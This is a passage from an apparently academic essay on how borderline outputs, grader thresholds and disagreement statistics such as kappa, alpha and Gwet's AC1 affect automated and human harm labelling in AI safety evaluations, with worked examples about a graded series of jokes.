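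Fixed thresholds on a single scale can't explain all the results, though. On 73 rules for an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o was now the more permissive model, labelling 62 conditions decidable, including all but one of the 48 that Llama did. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they mention database fields, such as a record of the customer's consent. If GPT-4o gives more weight to such features than Llama, the models differ in their criteria as well as their thresholds.

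Reversals after rewording are more damaging. They are compatible with vagueness, since we would expect small changes to flip labels near a threshold and leave clear cases alone. But a grader that labels the same condition differently because of its wording isn't applying any fixed line, permitted or not. An evaluator has reason to treat this as a fault whether the boundary is fuzzy or sharp but unknown, because it adds noise unrelated to what the rule requires.

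Rhodes might reply that the paper only requires models to recognise hard cases, not to label them correctly. A model can be unsure how to label joke 11 and still reliably recognise that it is hard. People are not very reliable at this either, since Hampton and colleagues' students often failed to repeat their "unsure" answers about categories. Rhodes had a person sort 53 FINRA rules, and agreement was again low, but one person's labels can't show whether people would disagree with each other as much as the models did.

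A more detailed rubric, with a decision procedure and worked examples, raised kappa on the regulatory text to between 0.55 and 0.69. But Rhodes reports that accuracy was 57.7% with this rubric and 88.8% without it. These accuracy figures are uncertain because the reference labels for the real rules came from a language model. Even so, they are a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, since instructions can lead graders to agree on a boundary that isn't the correct one, if a correct one exists.

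### Panels of automated graders

Many evaluators deal with disagreement by combining several models. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Omni-SafetyBench*, a benchmark of 23,328 harmful requests in text, images, audio and video. Five models decide by majority vote whether each response is harmful: Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. If they split three to two, the researchers mark the response as uncertain and send it to a person.

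This keeps more information than a simple majority, but a close vote is an unreliable sign of a borderline case. Suppose each of five graders independently has a 69% chance of calling joke 11 harmful. They will split three to two in only 46% of votes. In the rest, at least four will agree, and joke 11 will get its label without review. Even joke 10, which each grader has exactly a 50% chance of calling harmful, would get its label without review in more than a third of votes.

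Real models are not independent, either. When all four of Rhodes's models called a condition from the regulatory text decidable, they were right 97% of the time by the reference labels. The figure was 83% for the credit agent's rules, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Unanimous agreement may therefore reflect only a shared bias.

Pan and colleagues also used two models to check whether generated images and videos matched the harmful phrases they were supposed to depict. The models agreed on 92.4% of the images and 88.7% of the videos. They mostly disagreed when one found a partial match and the other didn't. After two rounds, three people resolved the remaining 96 cases. Whether a partial match counts as a match depends on where the threshold is set, so the reviewers may have been setting that threshold rather than correcting a model's mistake.

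The same problem arises when an evaluator compares a panel's labels with those of human reviewers and sorts the disagreements by cause. Suppose she attributes 15 of 20 disagreements to "borderline severity" and 5 to "judge error". On a threshold account, the panel made 5 errors. On the epistemic account, someone was also wrong in each of the other 15 cases, so the panel made anywhere from 5 to 20 errors. By separating the two causes, she has assumed that a disagreement about severity isn't an error. Cultural context raises a similar problem when a remark is insulting in one country and friendly in another, because the panel made a mistake only if the policy says whose standards apply.

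### Checking an automated grader against people

Evaluators usually decide whether to trust an automated grader by counting how often it matches people's gold labels, as Li and colleagues did to test their checklists. Evaluators with several graders to choose from pick the one with the highest match rate or the best chance-corrected agreement.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that this method can select the wrong grader when people consider more than one label reasonable. Their explanation separates three things that contribute to a person's recorded label. She has a stable response set, meaning the labels she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. She may make an error, such as overlooking a label she would normally consider reasonable. Finally, if the format forces her to pick one label, she has to choose from the set in some way. For a single output, they write this as

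O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* lists the share of people with each stable response set. The matrix E contains the chances of recording a different set by mistake, and F contains the chances of picking each label from a given set. O is the resulting distribution of forced-choice labels, which is usually all the evaluator sees.

Suppose 100 people grade joke 10. If they worked carefully, 20 would consider only "harmful" reasonable, 30 would consider only "not harmful" reasonable, and 50 would accept either. But suppose 5 of those 50 carelessly overlook "harmful" and another 5 overlook "not harmful". Then 25 people record only "harmful", 35 record only "not harmful", and 40 record both.

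Under forced choice, the 40 people who recorded both labels must pick one. If only a quarter of them pick "harmful", perhaps because the rest want to give the joke the benefit of the doubt, the evaluator sees 35 labels of "harmful" and 65 of "not harmful". The gold label is then "not harmful", although 65 of the 100 people recorded "harmful" as a reasonable label.

Suppose the evaluator runs two automated graders, A and B, many times each on joke 10. Grader A produces the same response sets as the people, but when it accepts both labels, it picks "harmful" three-quarters of the time under forced choice. Grader B never accepts both labels.

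| | Only "harmful" | Only "not harmful" | Both | Forced choice: "harmful" | Response set includes "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Grader A | 25% | 35% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Grader B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

Conventional validation favours grader B because it matches the people's forced choices perfectly, while grader A's majority label, "harmful", doesn't match the gold label. But if the evaluator wants to block any output that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful, joke 10 should be blocked, based on the people's response sets. Grader A would block it, and grader B would let it through.

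No amount of forced-choice data can reveal this problem because, as Guerdan and colleagues prove, infinitely many distributions of response sets can produce the same forced-choice labels. They propose comparing response sets directly. For each label, the evaluator takes the share of people who include it and subtracts the share of the automated grader's runs that include it, then squares the differences and adds them up. For joke 10, grader A gets a perfect score of 0, and grader B gets (0.65 − 0.35)² + (0.75 − 0.65)², or 0.10.

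If the evaluator already has forced-choice labels, she can ask a small sample of people for both a forced choice and every label they consider reasonable, then estimate how often people who pick one label also consider the other reasonable. In the example, 30 of the 65 people who picked "not harmful", or 46%, also considered "harmful" reasonable. Adding those 30 to the 35 who picked "harmful" gives 65, the correct number of people who considered "harmful" reasonable. In the experiments, a sample of 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information.

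### How much worse is the chosen grader?

In their published paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. They found that conventional validation selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected. In an early version of the work, which tested five commercial models on the toxicity of online comments, the gap was 34%.

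These are worst cases, and in some tasks the conventional method picked the best grader. In one of the tasks where it did worse, rating the fluency of summaries, it picked GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude Sonnet 3.5, which increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. Most of the tasks concerned qualities such as fluency, relevance or factual consistency rather than harm, so the size of the problem for safety labels remains uncertain.

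A more important limitation is that the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who picked one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values based on the behaviour of the automated graders. For fluency, graders that picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. The results show how far validation could go wrong if people vary as much as models do. Researchers would need to collect response sets from people to measure the actual error.

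The calculations also assume that this rate is the same for every output in a task, which is unlikely for the joke series. Almost nobody who labels joke 1 "not harmful" would also accept "harmful", but many people who label joke 10 "not harmful" would. Applying an average rate to both would overstate the doubt about joke 1 and understate it for joke 10. The model also assumes that people with the same response set all choose the same way, which rules out a cautious grader who always picks "harmful" when in doubt.

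Stable response sets may also be rare in borderline cases, because accepting both labels is similar to answering "unsure" and may be just as unstable. The decomposition has to count a change between sessions as error, but a grader who accepts both labels for joke 10 today and only "harmful" next week may have been equally careful both times.

The decomposition is compatible with both accounts of vagueness because it defines error by comparison with the grader's own careful judgement. A threshold theorist can read the response set as the labels the meaning of "harmful" permits. An epistemicist can read it as the labels a sensible person could give without knowing where the boundary lies. She would add that a careful grader who accepts only "harmful" may still be wrong, and that an automated grader can match people's response sets without being accurate. Matching them still makes the automated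 grader a better substitute for those people, which is what this kind of validation measures.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend preventing the problem where possible by adding a "maybe" option and telling graders exactly when to use it. Otherwise, evaluators should collect response sets. These take people more effort, but an automated grader needs no more computation to give a response set than to give one label. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the full distributions of labels instead of the majority labels. In the example, this comparison would still favour grader B, since its distribution is identical to the people's.

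### What a single label leaves out

Forcing one label may do harm beyond choosing the wrong grader. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a word, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle its meaning. "Harmful" is one of the paper's examples. It can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even within emotional harm, it is often unclear which cases count.

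People and institutions settle the meaning of words all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often need to as well. They still argue for treating models differently, because a single model applies its interpretation to an enormous number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no named author to question and no procedure for appeal.

All three apply to automated grading. If a hundred people with different thresholds label the outputs, their strictness and leniency partly cancel out in the harm rate. If one model labels them all with a threshold of 9, nothing offsets its strictness. The graders at MacFarlane's training session could also have rejected a proposal to count joke 9 as harmful, but when a model applies that threshold, nobody has proposed it, so there is no proposal to reject.

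Of the risks Gur-Arieh and colleagues list, the most relevant to borderline outputs is that a forced label hides the grey area. They compare this with qualitative research, where researchers sort interview extracts into themes. Researchers sometimes keep extracts that don't fit in a "miscellaneous" group and return to them later, and these extracts can show that the themes need revising. Joke 10 could similarly show that a harassment policy needs revising, but the policy writer has no reason to look at it if an automated grader has already labelled it "not harmful".

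A model's interpretation can also become entrenched when people reuse its labels as the correct answers in a new dataset. If developers then train or test the next automated grader on those labels, a threshold that nobody deliberately chose becomes the standard for later graders. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also worry that models will all come to interpret words in the same way. The six graders in the multilingual study were far from doing so. Their disagreement may be a greater danger for now, since an evaluator who replaces one model with another could change the measured harm rate under the same policy.

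The paper classifies risks and gives examples of each, but doesn't measure how often they occur in safety evaluations. Its definition also assumes that several interpretations are legitimate. An epistemicist would deny this when the interpretations differ only in where they draw the line. She could still object to losing the record of doubt, because an evaluator who sees only "not harmful" for joke 10 can't tell that the grader might have been wrong.

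## Statistics of disagreement and what they assume

In their multilingual study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported how often labels matched as well as alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. They reported both because graders in safety evaluations often give nearly everything the same label, and alpha can then be low even when the graders almost always agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same label. Two graders who call almost everything safe will often agree by luck, so Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement we would expect by chance:

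κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their overall share of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. If Ana labels a fraction a of the outputs harmful and Ben labels a fraction b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is negative if pₒ is below pₑ.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger panels. If k of n graders call an output harmful, the share of pairs of graders who agree about it is

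P = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

When three of five graders call joke 11 harmful, four of the ten possible pairs agree, so P is 0.4. The average of P over all outputs replaces pₒ, and pₑ becomes h² + (1 − h)², where h is the share of all labels that are "harmful".

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between labels for the same output, and Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the labels and paired them at random. Alpha still works when some graders skip some outputs. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends it over Fleiss's kappa for incomplete data and for ordered labels. On an ordered scale, alpha can give large disagreements more weight. With squared distances, a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.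 Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better but make the result even harder to interpret.

Suppose Ana and Ben label two sets of 1,000 outputs. They disagree about 100 outputs in each set, but harmful outputs are common in the first and rare in the second.

| | Balanced set | Mostly safe set |
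|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 450 | 20 |
| Both say "not harmful" | 450 | 880 |
| Only Ana says "harmful" | 50 | 50 |
| Only Ben says "harmful" | 50 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha match Cohen's kappa here to two decimal places. In the second set, each grader says "harmful" only 7% of the time, so they would agree 87% of the time by chance and have little room to exceed that. Kappa can therefore be low even when agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In an extreme case from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automated summaries of court rulings, two annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time but had a kappa of −0.11.

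Gwet's AC1, the last row of the table, uses a different estimate of chance agreement, 2h(1 − h), which shrinks when one label is much more common than the other. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for how models support people in a crisis, reports both AC1 and kappa for three clinicians who judged responses on several criteria. For de-escalation, where the base rate was close to 0.45, kappa was 0.614 and AC1 was 0.623, but the two differed sharply where one label was much more common.

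*DistressBench* treats AC1 as the more faithful summary in such cases, but the low kappa in the mostly safe set also reflects a real problem. When Ana calls an output harmful, Ben agrees in 20 cases out of 70, or 29%, compared with 90% in the balanced set. An evaluator who wants to count rare harmful outputs should worry about this, and she would not see it from an AC1 of 0.89. She can learn more from the four counts at the top of the table than from any of the coefficients.

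Kappa also depends on which outputs the evaluator selects. If Ana's threshold is 9 and Ben's is 12, their kappa for the whole joke series is 0.72. If they label only jokes 5 to 15, it falls to 0.49, although neither threshold has changed. Ferrao and colleagues found a kappa of 0.55 for prompts chosen for their difficulty, so that figure is not comparable with a kappa for an ordinary test set.

Agreement between people also doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy. In *DistressBench*, a panel of automated graders agreed with the clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.73 against 0.64). Differences in threshold alone can produce this result. If three graders have thresholds of 8, 11 and 14, pairs of them disagree about four jokes on average, whereas a panel with a threshold of 11 disagrees with each grader about two on average. The panel agrees more because its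 threshold is in the middle, which needn't make it more accurate.

### Where in a series graders disagree

A single coefficient cannot show whether graders slip at random or disagree only about borderline cases. Suppose we sort the balanced set by severity into five bands of 200 outputs. The 100 disagreements could fall in either of these ways:

| Band | Disagreements from scattered slips | Disagreements near a threshold |
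|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 20 | 0 |
| Mild | 20 | 5 |
| Middle | 20 | 90 |
| Bad | 20 | 5 |
| Worst | 20 | 0 |

Kappa is 0.80 in both columns. In the first case, the evaluator should look for careless graders or a confusing labelling page. In the second, closer attention from the graders might make little difference, so she should look at what the policy says about the middle band.

If Ana and Ben applied fixed thresholds to the same scale, the stricter of them would give the "harmful" label every time they disagreed. A 50-50 split in who gives that label therefore rules out two fixed thresholds on one scale, even when all the disagreements are in the middle. Either their readings or thresholds vary, or they rank the outputs differently.

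The evaluator can display this by plotting the share of "harmful" labels at each position in a graded series, with the rate of disagreement between two graders underneath. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021), in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, made a similar plot for words such as "cloudy". People looked at photographs and answered "Is it cloudy?" by moving a slider from "no" to "yes". The average answers followed an S-shaped curve, and the annotators differed little even in the middle. A model trained on yes-or-no answers gave answers near the extremes and was sometimes confidently wrong about borderline images.

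The plot's curve was bound to rise because the researchers ordered the photographs by people's average ratings and then plotted those same averages. They also excluded annotators who were on the majority's side of the slider less than 75% of the time, which reduced the spread. For harm labels, evaluators should instead take the order from how they built the series, or from separate graders who compare the versions in pairs.

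### Inferring a hidden true label

Instead of reporting disagreement, an evaluator can try to infer the correct labels from the graders' conflicting ones. The best-known method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, is a latent-class model in which each output has a hidden true label, "harmful" or "not harmful". Each grader has an error table with two entries: how often she says "harmful" when the output is truly harmful, and how often she says it when the output isn't. The model also assumes that, given the true label, graders err independently.

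Nobody knows the true labels or the error tables at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Compare each grader's labels with that guess and fill in her error table.
3. Use the error tables to calculate the probability that each output is truly harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each output by its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

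Step 3 gives more weight to reliable graders. Suppose half of all outputs are harmful. Ana says "harmful" for 90% of harmful outputs and 30% of the others, Ben for 60% and 5%, and a third grader, Carla, for 80% and 20%. Ana and Carla call joke 11 harmful and Ben doesn't. These three labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 if the joke is truly harmful, and 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.057 if it isn't. The probability that joke 11 is harmful is 0.288 ÷ (0.288 + 0.057), or 83%.

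The model assumes from the start that joke 11 has a true label, so this figure isn't evidence that it has one. This shows when the labels come from three graders who make no errors but draw the line in different places, with thresholds of 8, 11 and 14. The majority label, which is the starting guess, is harmful for every joke from 11 onwards. Measured against that guess, the middle grader is always right, the strict one wrongly condemns 3 of 11 acceptable jokes, and the lenient one misses 3 of 10 harmful ones. Since the middle grader's error table shows no errors, step 3 gives every joke a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the estimates never change again. The result is a probability of 1 that joke 11 is the first harmful one. If a grader with a threshold of 9 replaces the lenient one, the model gives that same probability to joke 9 being the first.

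Neither a good nor a poor fit between the model and the labels would settle whether each joke has a true label. The model fits these labels imperfectly because it assumes that the strict grader's errors are spread over every acceptable joke, whereas the supposed errors all fall on jokes 8 to 10. But an epistemicist could repair the fit by letting errors become more common near the hidden boundary, so the poor fit is evidence only against the simple error tables. Even an epistemicist has reason to distrust the model's estimates, since the method cannot detect an error that all the graders share.

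The method is useful for questions that everyone accepts have a right answer, such as whether a response contains a working phone number or breaks a rule whose meaning the policy's author has already settled. For these questions, it can identify careless graders and let the others outvote them.

### Separating thresholds from noise

Threshold models do without a true label. They give each output i a position xᵢ on a scale of harmfulness and each grader g a threshold t_g, and they allow for some noise:

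probability that grader g labels output i "harmful" = Φ((xᵢ − t_g) ÷ σ)

In this signal-detection version, Φ is the bell-curve function from the two grading models, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, replaces Φ with a very similar curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(xᵢ − t_g)). In a test, xᵢ would be a pupil's ability and t_g the difficulty of a question. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a version with an extra parameter for the steepness of the curve.

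The two grading models were extreme cases, one with noise and a shared threshold, the other with different thresholds and no noise. Suppose thresholds vary between graders with a standard deviation of τ. From a single round of labels, each from a different grader, we can estimate only the total spread, √(τ² + σ²), which was 2 in both models. Repeated labels from the same graders let us separate τ from σ. The table shows this separation for joke 10, at the centre of the curve.

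| Graders who repeat their label | Stable share of variance | Threshold spread (τ) | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 82% | 0.85 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Order reversals in a single round of labels also provide some of this information.

The evaluator cannot determine several things from the labels, however many they collect. Adding 3 to every position and every threshold leaves all the probabilities the same, so the scale has no natural zero. Multiplying positions, thresholds and noise by 2 also leaves them the same, so the scale has no natural unit. The labels also don't reveal whether the noise comes from the grader's reading of an item or from a shifting threshold. Most importantly for the philosophical question, the formula contains no term for the real boundary, so it is compatible with both accounts of vagueness.

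Two graders who consistently disagree about one joke may also be using different criteria rather than different thresholds. To tell which, the evaluator needs to see how they label other outputs. If Ben is lenient in general, he should also be lenient about jokes on Martin's accent.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates some of these sources for automated graders. He used 36 AILuminate prompts and responses from four models, which gave 141 items, and varied the grader, the wording of the grading prompt and the temperature, with repeated runs. About 94% of the items were safe, and the variation was concentrated on the rest, where graders disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Leaving out prompts and temperature, the error in the average score follows this formula:

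variance = (items ÷ N) + (graders ÷ M) + (items × graders ÷ NM) + (repeat noise ÷ NMR)

Each word stands for the variance from that source, N is the number of items, M the number of graders and R the number of runs. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, differences between items for 20.8%, and the interaction of item and grader for 16.7%. Repeat noise was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% of this variance, because it shrinks with every extra item and run. The grader term shrinks only with more graders, so adding a thousand items but keeping one grader narrows the interval around that grader's threshold.

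When the labels are yes or no, differences in graders' thresholds alone produce both a grader term and an interaction, so the two terms don't separate differences in strictness from differences in criteria. With thresholds of 9 and 12, Ana labels 14 percentage points more of the series harmful than Ben does, and the whole difference falls on three jokes. An additive model such as Messing's records the 14 points as a grader effect and their concentration on three jokes as an interaction. To tell whether the graders' criteria differ, the evaluator still has to look at the items.

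### Distributions as the target

An evaluator can aim to reproduce the spread of people's labels instead of finding one right label. If half of a large group calls joke 10 harmful, a good automated grader or panel should label it harmful half the time. The evaluator then needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Below, grader A gives the label "harmful" in 69% of its runs and grader B in all of them.

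| Distance from people's 50–50 split | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference per label | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sum of squared differences | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.08 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum, over all labels, of the share of people who chose the label times the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the grader's. It is infinite if the grader never uses a label that some people use, so it is a poor choice for graders at a temperature of 0. The Jensen–Shannon distance stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

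Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, convert the squared difference into a number of people. If people split evenly, one randomly chosen person's label has an expected squared error of 0.5, and the average of m people's labels has an expected squared error of 0.5 ÷ m. Grader A, with an error of 0.07, is therefore worth about seven people, and grader B is worth one. On three tasks of judging how sentences relate, a panel of 32 models was worth only 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Adding more models of the same sort would barely have helped, because the models shared many of their errors. The tasks had nothing to do with harm, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating the spread of a large automated panel as the spread of human opinion.

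Li, Yu and Li distinguish their target, the distribution of labels, from a hidden true label. Both accounts of vagueness can accept that distribution as a description of what people do. But it depends on a choice about whose labels count, and it includes slips and misunderstandings as well as considered differences. A 50–50 split can come from two groups with firm, opposing views or from one group in which everyone is torn. The slider ratings of cloudy skies suggest the second is possible, since annotators who might have split over yes or no largely agreed on an intermediate position.

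### Scales with a middle band

Some evaluators reserve part of the scale for borderline outputs. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, did so for HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses to attempts to trick models into producing harmful content. People scored each response from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as safe, 5 and 6 as suspicious, and 7 to 10 as unsafe. The researchers kept the suspicious band narrow because borderline harm is the hardest to judge consistently.

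A narrow band of 5 to 6 limits how many outputs evaluators call suspicious, but it doesn't make the scores steadier. If a grader's scores for one response vary around 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, she will give it a 5 or a 6 only about half the time. The band also has two cutoffs instead of one, between 4 and 5 and between 6 and 7, and graders can waver at each. We would expect this, given the finding that people often fail to repeat their "unsure" answers about categories.

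The researchers first had one person and two automated graders score each response. If the three scores differed by more than two points, two more people reviewed the response without seeing the automated scores. This rule is good at catching large scoring mistakes but poor at catching disagreement about where the bands begin. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 4 would trigger a review even though all three mean "safe", while scores of 4, 5 and 6 would not, even though they fall in two bands.

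Lin and colleagues used the scores to test automated graders that debate. A critic argues that a response is unsafe, a defender argues that it isn't, and a third agent decides. With one small model, Qwen3-14B, debate achieved a kappa of 0.73 against the human labels, compared with 0.55 for an earlier multi-agent method and 0.76 for a single call to the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have had a slight advantage because it was one of the two automated graders that triggered reviews, so people were more likely to correct a label if GPT-4o disagreed with it. The kappas are for a binary label, so the suspicious responses had to be counted as either safe or unsafe before the comparison. We can't tell from the overall figures whether debate helped with borderline responses in particular.

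### More outputs or more graders?

An evaluator who can afford 1,000 human labels could have one person label each of 1,000 outputs or 20 people label each of 50. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree*, using data from several labelling projects. They found that 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough to compare two models reliably on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten graders per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that more items help most if the goal is to match the majority vote, while more graders per item help most if the goal is to match the range of opinion. They think the usual one to five graders per item is often too few.

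Those simulations treated each label as independent, but a strict grader is strict about every output she sees. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling whole graders from DICES, a dataset in which every grader rated every conversation. They compared an ideal model with one that had 20% of its labels randomly altered. Using mean absolute error, 1,000 labels were enough to detect the difference when they drew new graders for each conversation, but they needed 2,500 when they kept the same graders across conversations. Using majority-vote accuracy, 25,000 labels were enough with new graders, but even 50,000 were not enough with the same graders.

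These budgets don't transfer directly to borderline outputs. The inferior model in the simulation made scattered errors, whereas two automated graders may differ only near the threshold, where a random sample contains few outputs. Some of the recommended designs use very few items. With 30% of the labels altered, for example, 1,000 labels are collected from 100 graders per conversation, which covers only ten conversations. A sample that small could reveal a bad model but would be useless for estimating a harm rate.

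Similar trade-offs arise when the evaluator checks an automated grader against people. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for cases where each person labels only a few items, needs more items if there are few labels per item or only two possible labels. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes querying an automated grader more often about the outputs whose scores vary most, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several graders that differ in reliability and cost. These methods would spend much of the budget on borderline outputs if those have the most variable scores. But a thousand queries about joke 10 would only give a precise estimate of those graders' average score for it.

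Messing's projections suggest stopping at three graders and three prompts. Compared with one grader and one prompt, that design would cut the standard error for his safety items by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts and eight runs of each would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On a fuzzy-boundary account, the smaller error means a more stable average over different thresholds, so the evaluator still needs the narrow and broad rates to show how much those thresholds could change the result.

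### A minimum design

An evaluator who wants to know why her graders disagree needs several graders per output, some outputs that the same graders label twice, and some series of near-identical outputs. With twelve people, a small version could look like this:

| Part | Outputs | Labels from twelve graders |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of ordinary outputs | 200 | 2,400 |
| Five series of nine versions, shuffled among the others | 45 | 540 |
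| Second labels two weeks later: 20 from the middle of the series, 20 ordinary | 40 | 480 |
| Total | 285 | 3,420 |

These numbers are derived from the threshold model, and nobody has tested this exact design. With twelve graders, the standard error of the estimated spread of thresholds would be about a fifth of the spread itself. The 20 outputs from the middle of the series would give 240 pairs of labels. If graders repeated their label in 67% of those pairs, the stable share of the variance would probably lie between about 0.34 and 0.66. That range would rule out both pure noise and perfectly fixed thresholds, but the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger because pairs from the same grader aren't independent.

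If only 6% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 200 will contain about 12 harmful ones. To estimate the harm rate, the evaluator should therefore use a larger sample with fewer labels per output, and rotate the graders so that no single grader's threshold determines the result. Repeated labels from automated graders are cheap, so she should use at least three models and several wordings of the grading prompt. Running the models at a temperature of 0 would hide how close each decision was.

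Whatever the budget, she should keep every individual label with an anonymous code for the grader who gave it. Pandita, Welty and colleagues could use only a few datasets because public benchmarks often omit these codes.

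## Scoring and reporting evaluations that contain borderline outputs

Evaluators usually score a grader by the share of outputs on which the grader matches the gold label, but joke 10 may not have a single correct label.

### Accepting more than one label

In the 2024 paper that contains the "Cheesehead" example, Guerdan and colleagues replace the gold label with a valid response set. This set contains every label that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions, so for the sentence about William it contains both "yes" and "no". Any answer in the set counts as correct:

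score = (items whose answer is in the valid response set ÷ all items) × 100%

An item is indeterminate if its set contains more than one label. In an experiment with randomly generated data, Guerdan and colleagues found that scoring against gold labels made a model's performance look worse than this measure did. The gap grew with the share of indeterminate items.

Determining the set for every item could take too much work, so they suggest two intervals that need less information. The prevalence bound needs only the share of indeterminate items, which an evaluator can estimate from a random sample. The partition bound needs a list of the indeterminate items. A rough way to make this list is to include every item on which grader agreement falls below some cutoff.

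Suppose an automated grader matches the gold label on 800 of 1,000 outputs, and either label counts as correct on the 100 outputs that are indeterminate. If the evaluator knows only these totals, the grader's score could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, because anywhere from none to all of the 100 could be among the 200 mismatches. If she also has a list of the indeterminate outputs and finds 60 of the mismatches on it, the score is at most 86%. It may be lower, because a list based on agreement will include some outputs on which graders disagreed only because one of them made a mistake.

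Guerdan and colleagues later used response sets to choose automated graders. They point out that it is a policy decision how many people must find the label "harmful" reasonable before an output counts as harmful. In the earlier example, 65 of 100 people found that label reasonable for joke 10, so the joke counts as harmful with a cutoff of 50% but not with a cutoff of 70%.

In an early version of the work, a small change to one assumption doubled the estimated share of toxic comments in Civil Comments, a public set of online comments with forced-choice labels. The researchers used a cutoff of 50%. They first assumed that people who hadn't picked "toxic" would never have accepted that label, then that 5% of them would have. The change moves a comment over the cutoff only if it was already just below it, such as one that 48% of people had called toxic.

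### Is any label in the set good enough?

Accepting any label the policy permits is a reasonable way to score a grader. If the policy permits any threshold from 8 to 14, both labels are valid for jokes 8 to 13, so graders with thresholds of 9 and 12 deserve the same score.

However, the rule also gives full marks to a grader that labels each of those six jokes by coin toss. It accepts all 64 ways of labelling them, including those that label joke 10 harmful and joke 11 not harmful. Only seven of the 64 match a permitted threshold. A stricter rule would accept a grader's labels for the series only if a single permitted threshold could have produced all of them.

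An epistemicist thinks only one label is correct for joke 10, but she could still use the rule to decide which graders to retrain.

The rule is too lenient if an evaluator uses it to call an output safe. The set for joke 13 includes "not harmful", although six of the seven permitted thresholds make that joke harmful. A model that told only jokes 8 to 13 would have a harm rate of 0% if the evaluator chose "not harmful" wherever it was valid, and 100% if the evaluator chose "harmful" wherever it was valid. The set gives no reason to prefer either choice, so the evaluator should report both results.

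### Two models with the same score

The narrow rate is the share of outputs that are harmful on every permitted threshold, and the broad rate is the share that are harmful on at least one. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 outputs from each of two models and sorts them all correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely harmful outputs | 40 | 55 |
| Borderline outputs | 60 | 15 |
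| Narrow rate | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Broad rate | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Borderline outputs with a majority for "harmful" | 20 | 5 |
| Rate by majority vote | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Rate after removing borderline outputs | 4.3% | 5.6% |

Model A looks safer by the narrow rate and model B by the broad rate. Majority voting gives both a rate of 6.0%, so a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that they behave differently. Removing the borderline outputs favours model A, which produced four times as many of them.

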